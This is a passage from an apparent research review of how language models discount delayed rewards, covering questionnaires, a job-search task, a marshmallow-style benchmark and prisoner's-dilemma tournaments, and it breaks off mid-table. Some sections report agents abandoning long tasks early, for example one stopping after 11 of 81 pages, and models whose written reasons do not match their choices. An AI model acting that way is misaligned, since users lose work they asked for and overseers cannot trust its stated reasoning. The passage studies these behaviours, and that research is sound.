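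Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. They used each model's indifference points to work out what a delayed dollar was worth to it now. They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to these values and compared the curves' average errors.

GPT-4o's values lay close to a hyperbola, while the best exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with size and the exponential fit got worse. Mazeika and colleagues excluded models with inconsistent answers from the main analysis, so this trend covers only models that gave a usable curve.

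They conclude that larger models place "considerable weight on future value", because a hyperbolic curve gives more weight to distant outcomes. This doesn't follow, since a good hyperbolic fit shows only the shape of the curve, and patience depends on the discount rate k. The table shows what $1,000 at each delay would be worth now to five imaginary choosers.

| Chooser | After 1 month | After 12 months | After 60 months |
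|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.02 per month | $980 | $806 | $455 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.083 per month | $923 | $500 | $167 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.5 per month | $667 | $143 | $32 |
| Exponential, halving every year | $944 | $500 | $31 |
| Exponential, 5% a year | $996 | $952 | $784 |

A hyperbola would fit each of the first three choosers perfectly, yet the most patient of them values money in five years 14 times as much as the least patient does. The exponential chooser with a 5% rate is more patient than any of them over this period. The hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.5 would give more weight to the future than that exponential chooser only for delays of more than about 137 years.

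The argument is sound for two discount curves that agree at some delay. If a hyperbolic chooser and an exponential chooser both halve the value of money a year away, the hyperbolic chooser gives more than five times as much weight to money five years away, but less weight to money one month away.

If a hyperbola fits a model's values much better than an exponential does, that may even be a sign of steep discounting. If a model discounted exponentially at 5% a year, a hyperbola could match its values to within a percentage point over all five years, so both curves would fit the data almost equally well. The curves differ clearly only if value falls a long way within the period tested. GPT-4o's poor exponential fit therefore suggests that it discounted more steeply here than the 6.7% a year that Fish and colleagues found when it chose for a user.

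It is also unclear why size would change the shape of the curve. Less random answers should improve both fits, so they can't explain why the exponential fit got worse. Larger models may have learned more from their pretraining text about how people discount. Mazeika and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why larger models' preferences in general resemble one another, but they did not test it for time preferences.

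### Newer models and one question about time

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared models by generation as well as size. It covered a large model, a smaller one and an older one from each of four families. The large models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. Each model answered 16 questions from psychology 100 times. Bini and colleagues classed each answer as rational, human-like (irrational in the way most people are) or neither.

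On the six questions about preferences, newer models gave fewer rational answers and more human-like ones than older models. Larger models also gave fewer rational answers than smaller ones, but the increase in human-like answers was not statistically significant.

Only one of the six questions was about time, and the rest were about risk. That question tested for hyperbolic discounting, which in people shows up as a preference reversal like the one with the stranger's million dollars. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like answer every time, and Llama 3 70B did so 93% of the time. GPT-4 was the exception among these four leading models, giving the rational answer every time. The overall trend towards human-like preferences is therefore weak evidence about time preference.

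GPT-4's result is also hard to reconcile with the near-perfect hyperbolic fit that Ross and colleagues reported for it. The question comes from a well-known review of research on discounting, so GPT-4 may have learned the textbook answer. Whether or not it did, a consistent answer does not show how patient the model is.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that tuning on human feedback partly causes the models' human-like preferences. Their comparison can't test this, because all 12 models, including the older and smaller ones, had some such tuning. The generations also differ in other ways. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on about 2 trillion, and the architecture of the other three families changed between generations.

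The comparisons by size have similar problems. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4 but give no parameter count for it. GPT-4o also came out later and scored higher on a standard knowledge test. Gemini 1.5 Flash is a compressed version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so its answers may partly reflect the compression. Llama 3 8B and 70B are the best-matched pair because they have similar architectures and training data.

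Asking each question 100 times gives a good estimate of how one model answers, but the study has only four pairs of old and new models. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the trend may not have continued.

### Money that arrives too late

A model may seem patient because it has ignored the dates. The deadline test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues helps detect this. It offers a choice between $20,000 in 6 months and a larger sum in 10 years. Each of the 30 models answered 960 prompts, which varied the deadline, the larger sum, the setting, the labels and the order of the options. In 288 of the prompts, the deadline was one, two or five years, so only the $20,000 would arrive in time. The coherence score is the share of these 288 prompts on which the model chose the $20,000.

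| Model | Correct when the deadline is 1 to 5 years away | Chose the larger sum, all prompts | Chose the larger sum, no deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, without written reasoning | 24% | 71.8% | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 50% | 58.9% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 39.0% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 36.9% | 88% |

A model that chose the larger sum when, and only when, it could arrive in time would choose it on the prompts with no deadline or a deadline of 10, 20 or 50 years, which make up about 40% of the total. The two commercial models come close to this figure. Qwen3-4B exceeds it, mostly because it chose money that would arrive too late, and so looks about twice as patient as GPT-5.4 across all prompts.

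The two Qwen models are the same size, but the second is a later version that its developer tuned to answer without written reasoning. The later version's coherence score is twice as high, but its choices depended on the order of the options. When the experimenters swapped them, it chose the same sum in only 6% of cases with a one-year deadline, none with a two-year deadline and 6% with a five-year deadline. The older version did so in 23%, 65% and 83% of cases. Its choices also changed more gradually with the deadline, although most of them were wrong.

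This comparison is the closest thing to a matched pair in research on time preference. It suggests that tuning can change how a model handles deadlines even if its size stays the same, but it doesn't show which part of the tuning was responsible. It also reveals little about patience, because both versions almost always chose the larger sum when there was no deadline. Any chooser with a discount rate below about 18% a year should choose the $100,000 over the $20,000, so a change in the rate from 5% to 15% would not have shown up.

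Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute a crude rule to the Claude models, a cut-off at 10 years. These models nearly always chose the $20,000 when the deadline was shorter than 10 years and the larger, later sum when it was exactly 10 years. The evidence for this rule is better for the smaller Claude models, whose choices at deadlines of 20 and 50 years depended on the order of the options. At those deadlines, Claude Opus 4.7 made the same choice in both orders 98% of the time. Because the later payment was always due in 10 years, a model using the cut-off would make the same choices as one that properly checked the dates. Moving the payment to three years and keeping a five-year deadline would distinguish the two.

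The order of the options can also create a false trend within a family, making the most capable model seem the most patient. With no deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the larger sum 62% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 55% and Claude Opus 4.7 94%. But Haiku chose the larger sum 100% of the time when it came second and 23% when it came first, and Sonnet's figures were 94% and 17%, so their averages reflect position more than patience. Order made little difference for Opus, whose figures were 96% and 92%.

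### Writing out reasons before answering

A model can write out its reasoning before it answers, even if it had no reasoning training. Comparing its choices with and without this step shows how the written reasoning affects them, because the weights are the same in both cases.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues made this comparison with a modified Kirby questionnaire. For each of the 27 items, they varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model switched between the two sums. They repeated the test with the model playing a heroin user, because people addicted to heroin discount more steeply than others.

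| Model and role | Answering directly: switching points found, median k | Reasoning first: switching points found, median k |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26 of 27, 0.018 | 10 of 27, 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 27, 0.057 | 12 of 27, 0.046 |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin user | 24 of 27, 0.033 | 3 of 27, 0.117 |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin user | 9 of 27, 0.002 | 13 of 27, 0.012 |

Even without written reasoning, these values differ greatly from those of the standard questionnaire. Qwen3-4B's k rises from 0.0025 to 0.018, and Qwen3-8B's from 0.0016 to 0.057. The 8-billion-parameter model therefore looks more patient than the smaller one on the questionnaire but less patient by the other method.

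Written reasoning made Qwen3-4B more present-biased. It often repeated that money today is useful for immediate needs, and kept choosing the immediate sum however large the later one became. In one case it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, which implies a k above 2.7 per day. Its average k nevertheless fell from 0.076 to 0.043. A lower k normally indicates more patience, but this average excludes the 17 items without a switching point, including those on which the model always chose the immediate sum.

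The evidence that reasoning made Qwen3-8B more patient comes from the heroin role. When it reasoned first, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original items, and sometimes wrote that waiting would help its recovery. It even chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. But its median k in this role was higher when it reasoned first, which suggests less patience, though the two medians cover different sets of items. Without the role, reasoning barely changed the model's average k.

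The reasons a model writes may not determine its choice. Playing the heroin user, Qwen3-4B once wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose $280 in 19 days. On another item, it argued for taking the money now in almost the same words at two prices a dollar apart, but it took the immediate sum at one price and waited at the other. Written reasoning also doesn't shift every model's choices in the same direction. Goli and Singh found that GPT-4 chose the later reward about twice as often when it gave its reasons first.

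*Sparks of Rationality* tested whether Qwen models that reason before answering respond sensibly to delay. It varied the delay d and the premium r, meaning how much larger the later reward was as a share of the sooner one. It then fitted the formula

probability of waiting = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A positive b₂ means that a larger premium makes the model more likely to wait. The coefficient b₁ should be negative, because a longer delay should make waiting less attractive.

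The model is indifferent when the expression in brackets is 0. Suppose b₀ is −1 and b₂ is 5. If b₁ is −0.01 per day, the required premium is 22% for a 10-day delay and 30% for a 50-day delay. If b₁ is +0.01, the premium falls from 18% to 10% over the same delays. Qwen3-4B showed this backward pattern, which no positive discount rate can produce. Qwen3-8B required larger premiums for longer delays, as expected, but discounted only weakly over short delays.

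The same paper found that reasoning before answering made models more consistent with four standard axioms of rational choice. One of these is transitivity, which says that a chooser that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. None of the four axioms concerns delay, so a model can satisfy them and still treat longer delays as more attractive. The paper analyzes preferences only in models that reason first, so its results on delay don't show whether Qwen3-4B would have done better or worse by answering directly.

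### Training to reason

Reasoning training changes a model's weights, so it could affect the model's choices even when the model answers directly. Switching written reasoning on and off in the same model can't reveal this effect. For example, when the deadline test set no deadline, Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum 97% of the time with reasoning on and 99% with it off. Written reasoning seems to have made little difference to this choice, but the comparison doesn't show what the model would have chosen without reasoning training.

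Comparing a reasoning model with an unrelated chatbot can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because too much else differs between them. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, which responded most strongly to instructions to be patient or impatient, both reason before answering, but they also differ from the other models in who built them and what data they were trained on.

The best matched comparisons so far concern risk. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles and found that the models fell into two distinct groups. Reasoning models mostly chose the gamble with the higher average payoff, and the order or wording of the options hardly affected them. Conversational models were much more sensitive to order and wording.

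Ge and colleagues then compared related open models with and without training for mathematical reasoning. They fitted a choice model with a decisiveness parameter, which is higher when small differences in value lead to firm choices. The table shows this parameter for gambles with possible gains and clearly stated probabilities. The fitting procedure capped it at 1,000.

| Pair | Conversational version | Reasoning version |
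|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 | 1,000 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56 | 726 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 215 | 1,000 |

The reasoning version of Qwen2.5-7B scored only 7 when the gamble was described with a list of past outcomes instead of stated probabilities, so its decisiveness depended heavily on how the gamble was presented.

If reasoning training also makes models' choices between sooner and later rewards less random, it could make them look more patient on some offers and less patient on others, without changing their discount rates. Under the choice formula that Goli and Singh used, a model that values the later reward 20% more than the sooner one would choose it 59% of the time when the noise level μ is 0.5, and 86% of the time when μ is 0.1. If the model valued the sooner reward 20% more, the same reduction in noise would lower its chance of choosing the later reward from 41% to 14%.

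Ge and colleagues also examined versions of the open models saved after each stage of tuning. They found no systematic effect from preference tuning or from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The conversational and reasoning versions of Olmo-3-7B start from the same pretrained model, so they suggest that the difference between the two may come mainly from the example answers used in the first stage of tuning.

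This is only a hypothesis, and it concerns gambles. If it also held for time preference, a reasoning model's patience might depend less on the discount factor γ and episode length used in reinforcement learning than on the worked answers it imitated beforehand. Those answers could teach the model a habit of calculating returns even if none of them mentioned waiting.

### How to isolate one stage of training

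No published study seems to isolate the effect of one training stage on a language model's time preference. Researchers could do this by taking an open model family with a public version from each stage, giving every version the same offers, and comparing each with the one before it.

Since the pretrained version doesn't reliably answer questions, researchers could write each offer as an unfinished sentence and compare the probabilities the model gives to the two possible endings. They would have to use the same format for the later versions, because changing the format could itself change the discount rate.

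To separate the effect of reasoning training from that of written reasoning, researchers would also test the versions from before and after this training, both with and without written reasoning. The discount rates in this table are invented to illustrate this comparison.

| Version | k when answering directly | k when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| After reasoning training | 0.004 | 0.003 |

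Here the training lowers k by 0.006 when the model answers directly, while writing out reasons lowers it by only 0.001 or 0.002. Comparing an ordinary chatbot that answers directly with a reasoning model that writes out its reasons first would show only the combined drop, from 0.010 to 0.003.

The offers should cover several delays and appear in both orders, so that researchers can tell a change in k from a change in noise or position bias. Deadline questions with varied payment dates would help check whether the model uses the dates at all. Any further training might shift the answers a little, so researchers should also give a copy of the earlier version the same amount of extra training on unrelated material.

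Even if results differed clearly between two training stages, we couldn't tell which feature of the later stage caused the difference, because each stage uses its own data, algorithm and settings. To test the effect of the discount factor, researchers would have to repeat one stage from the same starting weights and change only γ.

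## Tasks in which the model has to wait

A model that answers a questionnaire doesn't have to wait for anything. Two kinds of experiment, one based on a job search and the other on the marshmallow test, come closer to measuring the time preference a model acts on. Their results conflict with each other and with those of the questionnaires.

### When to accept a job

In 1970, the economist McCall described a worker who receives one job offer a day. The worker can accept and keep that wage for good, or refuse, collect unemployment benefit and see another offer the next day. Refusing costs money today but may lead to a higher wage, so the worker's choices show how much they value later income.

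Suppose the benefit is 50 a day, and each offer is either 100 or 200, with equal chance. A worker who refuses 100 loses 50 today. If the worker then accepts whatever comes next, the wage from tomorrow on will average 150, a gain of 50 a day. With a discount factor of δ per day, that gain is worth

50 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 50δ/(1 − δ)

This is more than the 50 lost today if δ is above 0.5, so accepting 100 is right only if δ is 0.5 or lower. At δ = 0.8, taking the 100 is worth 500 in total and waiting for the 200 is worth 750.

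When offers can take many values, the lowest wage the worker will accept is called the reservation wage. A higher discount factor δ raises it, as *Discretionary Extensions to Unemployment-Insurance Compensation and Some Potential Costs* (2023) shows for workers whose benefits run out. A researcher who knows the benefit, the range of offers and the reservation wage can infer δ.

### What language models accepted

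In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They told each model that it was an unemployed worker who wanted to maximise lifetime income, and gave it the benefit, the mean and standard deviation of the offers, the chance of dying each day, and one current offer. The model had to answer yes or no.

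Many models recognised McCall's problem in early tests, so the researchers also wrote two disguised versions. In one, the model was selling a good in a market. In the other, it owned a financial asset that paid a regular dividend, and buyers offered to replace the dividend with a larger or smaller payment.

Before estimating δ, Cook and colleagues checked whether each set of answers had a clear switching point. They fitted one acceptance rate to the offers below a possible switching point and another to the offers above it, then compared this with a single acceptance rate for all offers. A set of answers passed if three conditions held:

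- Two rates described the answers better than one, after a penalty for the extra complexity.
- The model accepted more often above the switching point than below it.
- The model gave the wrong answer less than half the time on each side.

Some switching points still didn't fit any discount factor, often because they were below the benefit. Even the most impatient worker should reject a wage lower than the benefit, but nearly all the models sometimes accepted one.

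The table shows how many sets of answers had a switching point and how many of those gave a discount factor, based on the number of observations in the paper's regressions. The last two columns show the average δ that the regressions imply when the benefit is below the average offer and the other settings are typical.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Switching point found | Discount factor found | δ, asset version | δ, job version |
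|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27) | 1,080 | 874 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24) | 1,030 | 736 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24) | 1,044 | 626 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Phi 4 (14) | 1,029 | 700 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning (14) | 758 | 324 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus (14) | 618 | 273 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| OLMo 2 (13) | 226 | 186 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Mistral v0.3 (7) | 134 | no regression | – | – |

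Across all versions, most models' average factors were between 0.2 and 0.8, far below usual estimates for people. The factors varied widely within each combination of model and version, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 in nearly every case. Larger models were generally more consistent, while the smallest, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost everything.

The two reasoning variants of Phi 4 were less consistent than the ordinary version. They gave a usable discount factor less than half as often and accepted more offers below the benefit. All three models are the same size and from the same family, so this comparison is closer than most. It doesn't show that reasoning training makes a model more or less patient, because Phi 4 looks more patient than Phi 4 Reasoning in the asset version but less patient in the job version.

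Disguising the task often changed δ more than one would expect if δ measured a stable preference. Four of the seven models with a measurable δ looked more patient in the job version than in the asset version, two looked less patient, and one did not change. Cook and colleagues suggest that models may have used what they knew about McCall's problem when they recognised it. But recognition can't explain all of the changes, because Phi 4's δ was also 0.34 lower in the market version than in the asset version, and both versions were disguised. Telling the models to play different characters had little effect.

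### Do these factors measure patience?

The model was prompted to maximise its lifetime income, and a dollar next year adds as much to that total as a dollar today. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would have a discount factor (δ) of 1, before accounting for the chance of dying. A lower δ could mean that the model was impatient despite the instruction, or that it was bad at the task.

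A simple rule of thumb could also produce low discount factors. Suppose offers are normally distributed with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20, and a model accepts any offer above the mean without considering the future. Its choices would imply a δ of 0.93 when the benefit is 100, 0.86 when it is 150 and 0.56 when it is 190, so the model would seem to become less patient as the benefit rose.

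The results partly fit this pattern. In four of the seven models, the estimated δ fell significantly as the benefit rose, and in six it rose significantly with the average offer. A true time preference should not depend on either the benefit or the average offer. Cook and colleagues did not test this particular rule, and the models may have used other rules.

Another check is the probability p that the worker dies each day, which ends the process. The worker should apply a combined discount factor of δ(1 − p), so a higher p should lower the reservation wage. In seven of the eight models, p had no significant effect on the reservation wage. In OLMo 2, a higher p raised it, which makes no sense for a worker who wants more income. A higher average offer raised the reservation wage in all eight models, so their answers did depend on some of the numbers.

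The missing effect is hard to interpret, however, because Cook and colleagues report it per standard deviation of p and don't give the range of chances they used. The expected effect also depends on how impatient the worker already is. Suppose the benefit is 150 and offers again average 200 with a standard deviation of 20. If p rises from 1% to 10%, a worker who doesn't otherwise discount should lower the reservation wage from about 227 to 204, but a worker with a δ of 0.5 should lower it only from about 175 to 173. A model that really discounted so steeply would have little reason to react to p, so its reaction would be hard to detect, and a model that ignored the future would not react either.

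The experiment also involved no actual waiting. Each offer came in a separate prompt, and a model that refused one did not then receive another. The job search therefore tests how a model handles a described sequence of steps, which makes it closer to a questionnaire than it appears. A version in which the model received offers one after another, and collected its benefit each time it refused, would measure enacted preference more directly.

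### Twenty steps with a marshmallow

In the Stanford marshmallow experiments, a preschool child could eat one treat right away or wait for two. Three researchers at Carleton University adapted this test for language models in two studies. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports 19,200 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 runs across eight models. The two studies may share most of their Gemini runs, since their numbers of early claims nearly match.

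Each run lasts up to 20 steps. At each step, the prompt states how many minutes have passed, and the model must either wait or eat the marshmallow. Eating gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while waiting through all 20 steps gives a reward of 2. The minutes exist only in the text, but the model does have to choose repeatedly to wait.

The researchers varied four features of the prompt, for 64 combinations in all:

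- The model played a child, an adult, a senior or a character of no stated age.
- It craved the treat, liked it, felt neutral about it or had no stated attitude.
- It either could or could not see what other agents were doing.
- Before acting, it either had to put questions to itself or could choose whether to do so.

Most runs ended with the larger reward. In the study of eight models, 14,025 runs, or 16.6%, ended early. The paper's figure is 17.6%, which seems to weight every combination of model and condition equally. About 6% of runs ended at the first step, and the chance of ending early was much lower at each later step. The rates were higher for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with 24.1% of its runs ending early and 12.5% ending at the first step.

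The share of runs still waiting at each step followed a different pattern for different models. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku were unlikely to claim at any given step. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B claimed mostly in the first few steps. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, the risk of claiming peaked early and again after step 14. The other two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek 3.1, are harder to classify because the paper puts each of them in different groups in different places.

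Discounting can explain the early peak but not the late one. With 20 steps to go, a reward of 2 is worth more than a reward of 1 now if the discount factor is above 0.966 per step. With 10 steps to go, it only has to be above 0.933. Waiting becomes more attractive as the larger reward gets closer, under both exponential and hyperbolic discounting, so a model that waits at the first step should wait until the end. If it waits 15 steps and then claims the smaller reward, something other than discounting must be responsible, such as a random slip. A model that slipped on 1% of steps would claim early in 18% of its 20-step runs.

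The test is also too easy to reveal ordinary differences in patience. If the minutes are literal, a hyperbolic chooser would claim the reward at the start only if it discounted at more than 0.05 per minute, or 72 per day. That is over 5,000 times the rate of the human controls on the Kirby questionnaire. Nearly any adult should wait 20 minutes to double a reward, and so should a model that imitates one.

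### Playing an impatient character

The characters made a large difference. The table shows odds ratios, which multiply the odds of claiming at a given step. For example, an odds ratio of 8.65 raises a 1% chance of claiming to about 8%.

| Change in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | All eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Child instead of adult | 66.3 | 8.65 |
| Senior instead of adult | 7.55 | 5.60 |
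| Likes the treat instead of craving it | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Neutral about the treat instead of craving it | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Can't see other agents | 0.78 | 0.99 (not significant) |
| Has to question itself instead of having the option | 1.42 | 1.10 |

When the researchers removed the character's age and attitude to the treat, the models waited to the end in almost every run. This is strong evidence that most of the early claims were caused by the characters rather than by any general impatience in the models. A model that claims the treat early while playing a child who craves marshmallows may just be playing the part well, even though the researchers count the run as a failure.

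The model wrote out its reasoning before acting, and Bogdanov and colleagues used another language model to sort its reasons for claiming the treat into seven categories. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and mostly agreed with the labels. Desire for the treat was the most common reason (37.4%), followed by a weighing of costs and benefits (34.4%), rules about what the character should do (12.8%) and fatigue (10.6%). The rest were copying other agents, confusion about the rules and a sense of special opportunity.

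These reasons fit the characters closely. Desire accounted for 53.8% of the claims by child characters, and costs and benefits for 63.8% of the claims by seniors. Fatigue was more common late in a run, at 19.7% of claims in the last six steps. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that models have learned how people write about resisting temptation and reproduce that writing in a similar situation, and they don't think the models were actually tired.

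Reasons with more words such as "because" and "however" were slightly more likely to be contradictory, supporting both waiting and claiming. Contradictions appeared in 0.43% of the reasons with the fewest such words and 1.89% of those with the most. The correlation was very weak, and the analysis left out the runs in which the model waited to the end, so it can't show whether reasoning makes a model more likely to claim.

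### Comparing words with actions

On the Kirby questionnaire, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a discount rate k of 0.0016 per day for Qwen3-8B and the Gemini and Claude models they tested. At that rate, a reward delayed by one day keeps 0.998 of its value. In the job search, even a model with a relatively high δ of 0.8 would act as if a reward kept only 0.8 of its value.

This difference becomes much larger over longer delays. The questionnaire's $75 in 61 days is worth about $68 today at k = 0.0016. At δ = 0.8 per day, it is worth less than a hundredth of a cent, so the chooser would prefer one cent today.

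In the marshmallow test, models without a character to play almost always waited. A chooser with a discount factor of 0.8 per step would have claimed immediately, because it would value the second reward at about 0.02 at the start. The models' patience therefore isn't limited to what they say. They acted impatiently only in the job search, which is also the task that requires the most calculation.

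The tests also covered different models. The job search used Gemma, Mistral, Phi and OLMo models, none of which appear in the questionnaire results reported by Rios-Sialer and colleagues. Some models in the marshmallow study had been tested with other questionnaires. GPT-4o mini, for example, showed almost no hyperbolic bias in the test by Malberg and colleagues and very rarely claimed the marshmallow early. But comparing these two results isn't useful, because the bias score doesn't measure patience and the marshmallow test detects only extreme impatience.

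No published study seems to measure stated and enacted time preference in the same model with matched rewards and delays. The closest work concerns other preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated how much weight models gave to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. It did this once with 15 standard preference tests and again with three games in which individual and group interests conflict.

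Preferences measured by the standard tests did not consistently predict how the same models played the games. Estimates from one game helped somewhat to predict play in the others. If the same is true of time preferences, a questionnaire may be a poor guide to how a model acts in a longer task, while its behaviour in one such task may help predict its behaviour in another.

A direct comparison would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask a model whether it would take 10 points now or 12 after five turns, then give it the same choice in a task where waiting takes five real turns. The delay should be in turns both times so that the results are comparable.

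### Other reasons to stop early

An agent that gives later rewards full weight may still stop early or take the first acceptable reward because it hasn't worked out what waiting would bring. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that agents that reasoned one step at a time made short-sighted choices early on and rarely recovered, even in environments with no randomness. Agents that explicitly looked ahead and compared whole sequences of actions stayed on a correct path much longer. Better planning alone could therefore make an agent look more patient.

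Abels and colleagues try to separate these causes statistically. Their model of decision-making includes a discount factor, a chance that the agent looks only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat its last action, and occasional random choices. Increasing the later reward could also help separate the causes. Suppose an agent takes a reward of 10 now over 12 after five steps. If it discounts at 0.9 per step, it should wait once the later reward exceeds about 17. If it looks only one step ahead, it will take the 10 however large the later reward is.

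Risk aversion can also look like impatience. Cook and colleagues assume that the worker values each extra dollar equally. A risk-averse worker might instead value a day's income at its square root, so that going from 50 to 100 matters more than going from 100 to 150. In the example with offers of 100 and 200, this worker should accept 100 at any δ up to about 0.59, rather than 0.5. If the worker's δ were 0.55, an observer who made the equal-value assumption would wrongly conclude that it was at most 0.5. The chance of dying adds more risk to waiting, and Cook and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be responding to risk more than to delay.

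The growing length of the text, which may make a model lose track of its instructions, is a poor explanation for some early stops in long tasks. *SkillHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks, describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after finishing 11 of 81 required pages. It had used 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls, and the software had not yet shortened any of the earlier text to make room.

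Gemini 3.8 Flash had a larger problem with stopping early on the same benchmark. Its success rate fell from 78.6% on tasks of about 64,000 tokens to 8.1% on tasks of about a million. In failed runs where it gave a final answer, the median unused share of its allowance rose from 18.1% to 96.1%. But stopping early isn't necessarily a fixed trait of a model. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the same tasks changed substantially when it ran in Codex, a different software environment for agents. Its weights were the same, so a time preference stored in them can't explain the change by itself.

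Models may also have learned a habit of finishing quickly. Cook and colleagues suspected from the start that models would be impatient, because developers train them to satisfy users with direct answers and few follow-up questions. Penalties for length could reinforce this habit. The habit would matter less in the job search, where the model gives one short answer whether it accepts or refuses. In the marshmallow test, claiming ends the run up to 19 answers early, yet most models kept waiting.

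The opposite problem, persisting for too long, is also common. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which gives agents 90 minutes for each of 46 computing tasks, 79% of unresolved runs ended because time ran out while the agent was still working, and far fewer ended because the agent stopped too soon. *BAGEN* (2026) asked agents during a puzzle game whether they could still finish within their budget. In runs that eventually failed, they answered yes more than 70% of the time even after using 60% of the budget. An agent that misjudges its chances can persist for too long or give up too early, and neither mistake is much evidence of how it values the future.

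The table lists a change that should make an agent wait longer under each explanation.

| Why the agent stops early | Change that should make it wait |
|---|---|
| It gives later rewards less weight | Make the later reward much larger |
| It doesn't plan far enough ahead | Spell out what each choice leads to |
| It has lost track of its instructions | Repeat them just before the choice |
| It dislikes risk | Guarantee the later reward |
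| It has a habit of finishing quickly | Require the same number of steps either way |

Some changes could work for more than one reason. For instance, a guarantee would also help an agent that was indifferent to risk but didn't trust the promise. Researchers would have to try several changes on the same agent and compare how much each one helped.

### Agents in real use

No published study seems to measure time preference in deployed agents, and Bogdanov and colleagues state that their marshmallow test is no substitute for such a study. The long-task benchmarks come closer to real work, but they don't offer a smaller reward for stopping early and a larger one for continuing. So an agent that stops after 11 of 81 pages has failed the task, but it hasn't chosen a sooner reward over a later one.

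Records of real use would be hard to interpret for a similar reason. Suppose a coding agent applies a quick fix instead of spending two more hours on a thorough one. The user may have wanted a quick fix, or the agent may have doubted that it could complete the thorough one. To infer a discount rate, a researcher would need to know how much the agent valued each result and what chance it thought it had of achieving each one. Companies could make this easier by occasionally giving agents tasks with a known payoff for each result, a fixed waiting time and no extra work during the wait.

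## Experiments that vary the chance of continuing

If an agent takes a small reward now because it expects to be stopped, it should become more patient once it learns that it will probably continue. The closest tests of this with language models use repeated games, in which a model can give up points now by cooperating, which may earn it more points later.

### When cooperation pays

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the usual payoffs to the first player.

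| First player's move | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting always earns more. If there may be further rounds, the other player can respond. Suppose the other player cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, and that another round follows with probability s. A player who always cooperates can expect a total of

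3 + 3s + 3s² + … = 3/(1 − s)

A player who defects gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round, for a total of

5 + s/(1 − s)

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − s) + s, which means that s must be at least 0.5.

An impatient player, who multiplies points by d for each round of delay, should cooperate only if d × s is at least 0.5, where s is the chance of continuing. This is because impatience and the chance of stopping shrink later points in the same way. If s is 0.75, d must be at least about 0.67. If s is 0.25, even a perfectly patient player (d = 1) should defect.

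The threshold also depends on the opponent. A tit-for-tat player copies the other player's last move, so it resumes cooperating one round after the other player does. Against it, alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5/(1 − s²), which beats steady cooperation when s is below two-thirds. Cooperating with an opponent who always defects only lowers one's score. A model may therefore defect because it expects its opponent to defect, even if it gives later points full weight.

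If players care only about their own points, a known last round removes their incentive to cooperate. Nobody can later punish a defection in that round, so both players should defect. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore has no later benefit either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves this for a similar game in which players make donations.

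### Tournaments with a stated chance of ending

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in tournaments against ten standard strategies, including tit for tat. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round. The prompt included this chance, the payoffs and an instruction to maximise total score. Strategies that scored well became more common in the next phase of the tournament.

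The table shows how often two of the models cooperated. The totals assume an opponent who never forgives a defection, and ignore a 30-round limit on matches.

| Chance of ending after each round | Expected total from cooperating | Expected total from defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
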